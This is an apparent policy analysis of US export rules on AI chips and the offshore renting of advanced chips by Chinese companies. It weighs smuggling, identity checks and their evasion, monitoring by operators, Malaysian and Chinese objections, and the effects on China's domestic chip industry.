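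Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A buyer in a country without strict controls orders the servers, and someone then ships them to China while records still list them in the buyer's country.

Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. His statement matters because Nvidia knows more than anyone else about where its chips go, but he did not estimate how many had reached China.

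The halt in shipments to Southeast Asia should make smuggling harder, at least for servers that travel through Malaysia and Indonesia. But Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is the United States, where buyers need no export license until the chips leave the country. If they are right, smugglers will still have their main source of chips.

Demand for smuggled chips will probably grow as renting becomes harder. Advertised prices for B300 servers in China rose in November, which fits this, although nobody knows whether anyone paid them. Few companies could replace a large lease with smuggled chips, because 10,000 B300s would cost $3.5 billion at October's black-market price, compared with $750 million abroad.

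### Will developers train at home and serve users from abroad?

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models inside China and run them for users from data centers elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI, which summarizes the forecast, says only that they may do this. The split makes technical sense because training needs far more chips in one place than running models for users does.

During training, many groups of chips each process a different batch of examples and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They then combine their results so that every group starts the next step with the same parameters. For the 395-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's H100 projection, one full set of changes is as large as the model itself. Sending it between two cities at 10 gigabits per second would take about eleven minutes, so the transfers alone would take more than 70 days in a 10,000-step training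 run. The same transfer takes less than a second over the H100's direct link, which runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

Researchers have developed methods that combine results less often, which makes distant sites more useful, but the US rule would probably still treat such sites as linked.

Serving users differs from training because requests are independent, so each copy of the model can answer them on its own. At one byte per parameter, a common setting for a finished model, the same model takes up 395 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. A data center with 757 H100s could run 94 separate copies without exceeding the threshold, but it could not train a comparable model fast enough to compete.

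China also seems to have enough foreign chips for the training. Corvino's estimate of all Chinese training equals about 34,000 H100s running nonstop for a year. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies have legally bought or smuggled chips equivalent to 912,000 H100s, which in theory is enough for even ten times as much training. But many of those chips are H20s and other weak chips, and no one knows how many of the better ones are in clusters large enough for a leading developer.

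The forecast is less convincing about serving models to users. The rule applies the same threshold to serving as to training, with an exception only for recommendation systems. Corvino estimates that Chinese developers need the equivalent of 431,000 H100s to serve their users, which would fill about 570 data centers just below the threshold. ByteDance could not run Doubao that way without licenses. China's limits on sending personal data abroad are another obstacle, since most of Doubao's users are in China.

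It would also waste the chips that China makes. Developers already use those mostly to run finished models, so it is cheapest to serve Chinese users at home on domestic chips and save the Nvidia chips for training. Data centers abroad would then be useful mainly for foreign users, who are fewer than Chinese users and closer to those data centers.

Developers that publish their models' weights may not have to rent chips even for those users, because foreign cloud companies can run the models for their own customers.

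## Should Chinese companies be allowed to rent advanced chips?

The main argument for restricting rentals is that a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. If Alibaba can rent 10,000 B300s in Johor, refusing to sell it 10,000 B300s does little to hold back its models. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this argument in its release announcing the November rule, which it said is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing limits through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

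John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls, according to Noah Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Parekh recalls Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, saying in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips, period", though large rentals stayed legal for almost three more years.

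Analysts make the same case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. According to Parekh, a former Biden official thinks Washington's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule mattered more than any sale to China, because Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. That sum includes chips for American cloud providers and local customers, so it is a poor measure of how much Chinese tenants use.

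### What a ban on sales achieves by itself

A ban on sales still has some effect if renting is legal. Autonomous weapons and systems for split-second battlefield decisions need chips on site, as Tan points out, so chips rented abroad would not serve. But renting is good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence. It would probably also work for designing weapons, one of the uses that BIS cited when it set the first limits in 2022. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

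Some critics of restriction doubt that any single Chinese company rents enough chips to matter. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. He says that many chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. This is a fair point about INF Tech, although it used more than seven times as many chips as a data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license. The argument doesn't apply to Tencent, which rents about 100,000 chips from Oracle.

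Restricting rentals might also give Washington more to bargain with. A Chinese company that can rent a B300 abroad has less reason to want a license for the weaker H200, so blocking rentals makes those licenses more valuable. Tan also presents an opposing argument, that Washington can cut off rentals only once and should save the threat for a time when Chinese AI looks more dangerous. Case-by-case licensing weakens that objection, since BIS can still approve or refuse each large lease. But the threat of a cutoff is weaker if Chinese companies have already reorganized their work to do without the chips.

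### Can an operator watch a tenant and cut it off?

People who favor allowing rentals stress that the chips stay outside China, so the data center's operator can lock out a Chinese tenant. American officials have no way to switch off a server inside China. They may also learn about Chinese developers from how those developers use the rented machines.

Computing providers already collect customer details for billing and technical data to keep their machines running properly, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a research paper on their role in AI regulation. Some also record how hard each chip is working and how heavily it uses its memory. Providers typically design their services so that they can't keep or inspect the most sensitive information about a customer's work.

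An operator could often tell from the technical data whether a tenant is training a model or serving users. Training keeps thousands of linked chips busy together for days or weeks, while requests from users rise and fall with the time of day. But a chatbot for online shoppers and a model for military planners could produce similar patterns. If the tenant leases the whole cluster and installs its own software, the operator may see little beyond electricity use and network traffic.

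The US government can see even less of what Chinese companies do on chips rented from foreign neoclouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, Tan writes, but a Malaysian neocloud is not an American provider. He thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries for this reason. *The Pilot*, a paper from the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, describes a "black compute network" of overseas sites that give Chinese users access to restricted chips without visibility or safeguards. The visibility argument therefore applies much better to rentals from Amazon or Oracle than to rentals from the neoclouds that made offshore rental controversial.

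An operator can cut off a tenant's access in minutes by closing its accounts or disconnecting its network, but long leases make this much harder commercially. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. An operator that broke such a lease without a legal reason could face a lawsuit and lose most of its income.

Washington also acts slowly on existing leases, as the November rule gives operators 90 days to get a license. If Nvidia's training projection assumed 8,000 H100s, a tenant with that many chips could train the same 395-billion-parameter model more than 100 times in that period. The operator could later prevent further training by cutting off access to its chips, but it couldn't take back weights the tenant had already downloaded.

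### Money and dependence on American technology

Renting also brings money to American companies. Parekh cites an estimate by Culper Research that more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year came from Chinese demand, including demand from customers outside China. Nvidia reported that about 7% of its revenue came from China in the six months through July 2026. Culper has bet against Nvidia's shares, which is a reason to be cautious about its estimate.

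If Chinese companies weren't allowed to rent advanced chips, Nvidia would lose little while other buyers are waiting for the same chips, but it would lose more if demand weakened. Neoclouds in Johor are more exposed because they can't move their data centers to where the other customers are.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, finds in *AI Export Controls* that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hinder foreign adversaries' military AI but also limit the development of American AI. The effect on an American cloud company would depend on how many ordinary foreign customers it had to investigate to find a few restricted ones.

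Nvidia argues more broadly that foreign developers who use its chips stay dependent on American technology. The main example is CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. A developer that has spent years building on CUDA has to rewrite and retest much of its code to move to Huawei's chips. Parekh argues that this arrangement gave Washington a dominant American technology and Beijing computing power while Chinese suppliers caught up.

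Supporters of restriction reply that dependence on CUDA doesn't stop a Chinese company from competing with OpenAI or Google. If the company can train an equally good model on rented chips, perhaps at lower cost, it may take customers from the American developers that paid to build the technology. Both sides can be right, because Nvidia, unlike OpenAI, profits when Chinese developers succeed on its chips. Allowing rentals therefore favors American chipmakers over American model developers, at least in part.

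### What would identity checks require?

A compromise would allow rentals with identity checks, reporting and size limits. Tan suggests strict checks on blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and an audit whenever a customer exceeds a set amount of computing power. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to find out whose money it is handling. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) adapts them to AI chips. For a neocloud in Osaka with a new customer that wants 5,000 B300s, the scheme would involve roughly these steps:

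1. Identify the company and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25%.
2. Ask what the chips are for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer plans to sublet them.
3. Watch for later changes, such as a larger order or a pattern of use that looks like training when the customer had described something else.
4. Share warnings with other providers, so that a customer whom one operator turns away can't simply go to the next.

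*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that providers should log usage under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they haven't verified. Regulators would inspect the logs.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security consulted American cloud companies on its earlier proposal, it learned that the information they collect before opening an account varies widely, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. Asking for so little may be reasonable when someone rents one chip for an afternoon. But a customer leasing a whole cluster negotiates a contract and arranges large payments, so the operator can learn much more about that customer with little extra effort.

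The obvious way to get around the checks is to use a shell company. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them meets the 25% ownership threshold, so the operator has to work out who controls it, and some of the owners may be acting for someone else. A lease worth hundreds of millions of dollars is harder to disguise, because a new company with no other business has to get the money from somewhere. In Megaspeed's case, deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary were larger than many of the hardware orders. The operator clearly knew who its customer was, so better identification by the operator would not have given it any new information.

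Resellers cause a different problem, because the Osaka neocloud may know a Japanese reseller well without knowing anything about the reseller's customers. BIS noted in 2024 that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities. Requiring operators to investigate subtenants helps only if the reseller answers truthfully or someone can audit the reseller.

A company can also rent small amounts of computing power from many operators. None of them would see the total unless they shared information, which competitors are often reluctant to do. Splitting the work this way is more practical for running models for users than for training them.

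Identity checks would probably catch careless tenants and make determined ones spend more on concealment. They would be less effective against an operator that profits from ignoring such concealment. Someone outside the deal would have to check the reports, but Tan cites government audits that found BIS was already struggling to enforce its rules on physical shipments.

The November rule already contains much of this middle course, including a threshold, individual review and an expectation that suppliers check who owns their tenants. It differs mainly in its threshold of 757 H100s, which is less than a tenth of the 8,000-chip cluster on Nvidia's chart. A rule that followed Tan's suggestion would exempt many more medium-sized leases, so BIS would have fewer applications to judge.

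### Objections from Malaysia and China

Any such rule has to work in other countries, whose governments have their own interests in the data centers. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). About $30 billion, including cloud computing, came in the first nine months of 2026, based on the ringgit figure in Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

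Malaysia's government first told operators to comply. On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani also asked Washington to clarify the rule and promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Malaysia officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

By December 1, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The new country requirement already exempts American companies, so lifting the limits on others would spare most of the companies it affects. But Malaysia can't make Nvidia's suppliers ship without a license, so Anwar's position has little immediate effect on who gets chips.

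But Washington needs Malaysia's help to find out what happens to the chips once they arrive there. Johari told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Without those names, Malaysia can hardly check who is renting the chips from the buyers. This is a practical reason for a reporting system to share information with the host country as well as with BIS.

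Some of the economic damage in Malaysia predates the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for planned data centers had stalled by November 13, three days before BIS released the rule. Lenders were already worried about smuggling investigations and possible controls, so allowing Chinese tenants again would not bring back all of the money.

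Beijing objects to the United States acting unilaterally and treating Chinese companies differently from others, and it can retaliate. In 2025, it restricted rare earth exports, partly because Washington had extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies and partly because of tariffs. Both sides suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, so retaliation could hurt the United States far more than losing rental income would.

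### Does restriction help Chinese chipmakers?

Restricting rentals reduces the computing power that Chinese developers have now, but it may also give them a reason to buy Chinese chips. Kurland (2026) discusses the rule's implications for industry and competition with China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The analysis comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that had studied the same problem in earlier rounds of controls.

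CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from February 2025, warned that the Biden administration's worldwide limits might help create the rival, China-centered set of AI technologies they were meant to prevent. The limits would have given countries such as Malaysia and India a reason to look for other suppliers. The November rule is narrower, but it gives Malaysian operators the same reason. For now, China has few chips to spare for them.

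CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Chinese companies adapted to the 2022 controls. Developers made up for weaker chips by using more of them, which was inefficient but worked. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, more advanced than the controls had aimed to allow. Progress continued under the controls, but this doesn't show that the controls caused it, because China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years.

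Beijing's behavior in 2025 suggests that it would have pursued the same goal anyway. On November 5, days after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to a truce on export controls, it told state-funded data centers to stop buying and using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). If American restrictions were the main reason for the push, the truce should have slowed it. The order did not cover leases abroad, however, so offshore rental remained one way for private companies to avoid switching to Chinese chips. By closing that option, the rule helps Beijing's chipmakers.

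More demand for Chinese AI chips won't increase supply much right away. If a wafer at SMIC yields 16 times as many working phone processors as large AI chips, each AI chip has to earn at least 16 times as much as a phone processor to justify switching production. A shortage of rented computing power could raise AI chip prices that much, but it would do little to reduce manufacturing defects.

The result depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip output grows. Suppose output starts at the equivalent of 250,000 H100s a year and doubles annually, and restriction moves that schedule forward by one year.

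| Year | Output with rentals allowed | Output with rentals restricted | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,750,000 |

If China lost all of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates it rents to a restriction, the extra chips would make up the loss early in the third year. If output grew by only 20% a year, that would take almost nine years. Both estimates are probably too short, because rentals would have grown without the restriction.

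Nobody seems to have measured how much restriction speeds up Chinese chip production, and a full year is a generous assumption. There is better evidence that restriction slows Chinese AI development in the short term. In Rhodium Group's model, ending rentals, smuggling and licensed H200 sales together doubles America's lead in computing power in 2027, though the model doesn't separate out the effect of rentals. Chinese developers also rarely use domestic chips for their main training runs. This evidence favors restriction if the next two or three years will decide the competition in AI, even if restriction eventually strengthens Huawei. Nvidia's loss of customers is a greater concern if the competition will last decades.
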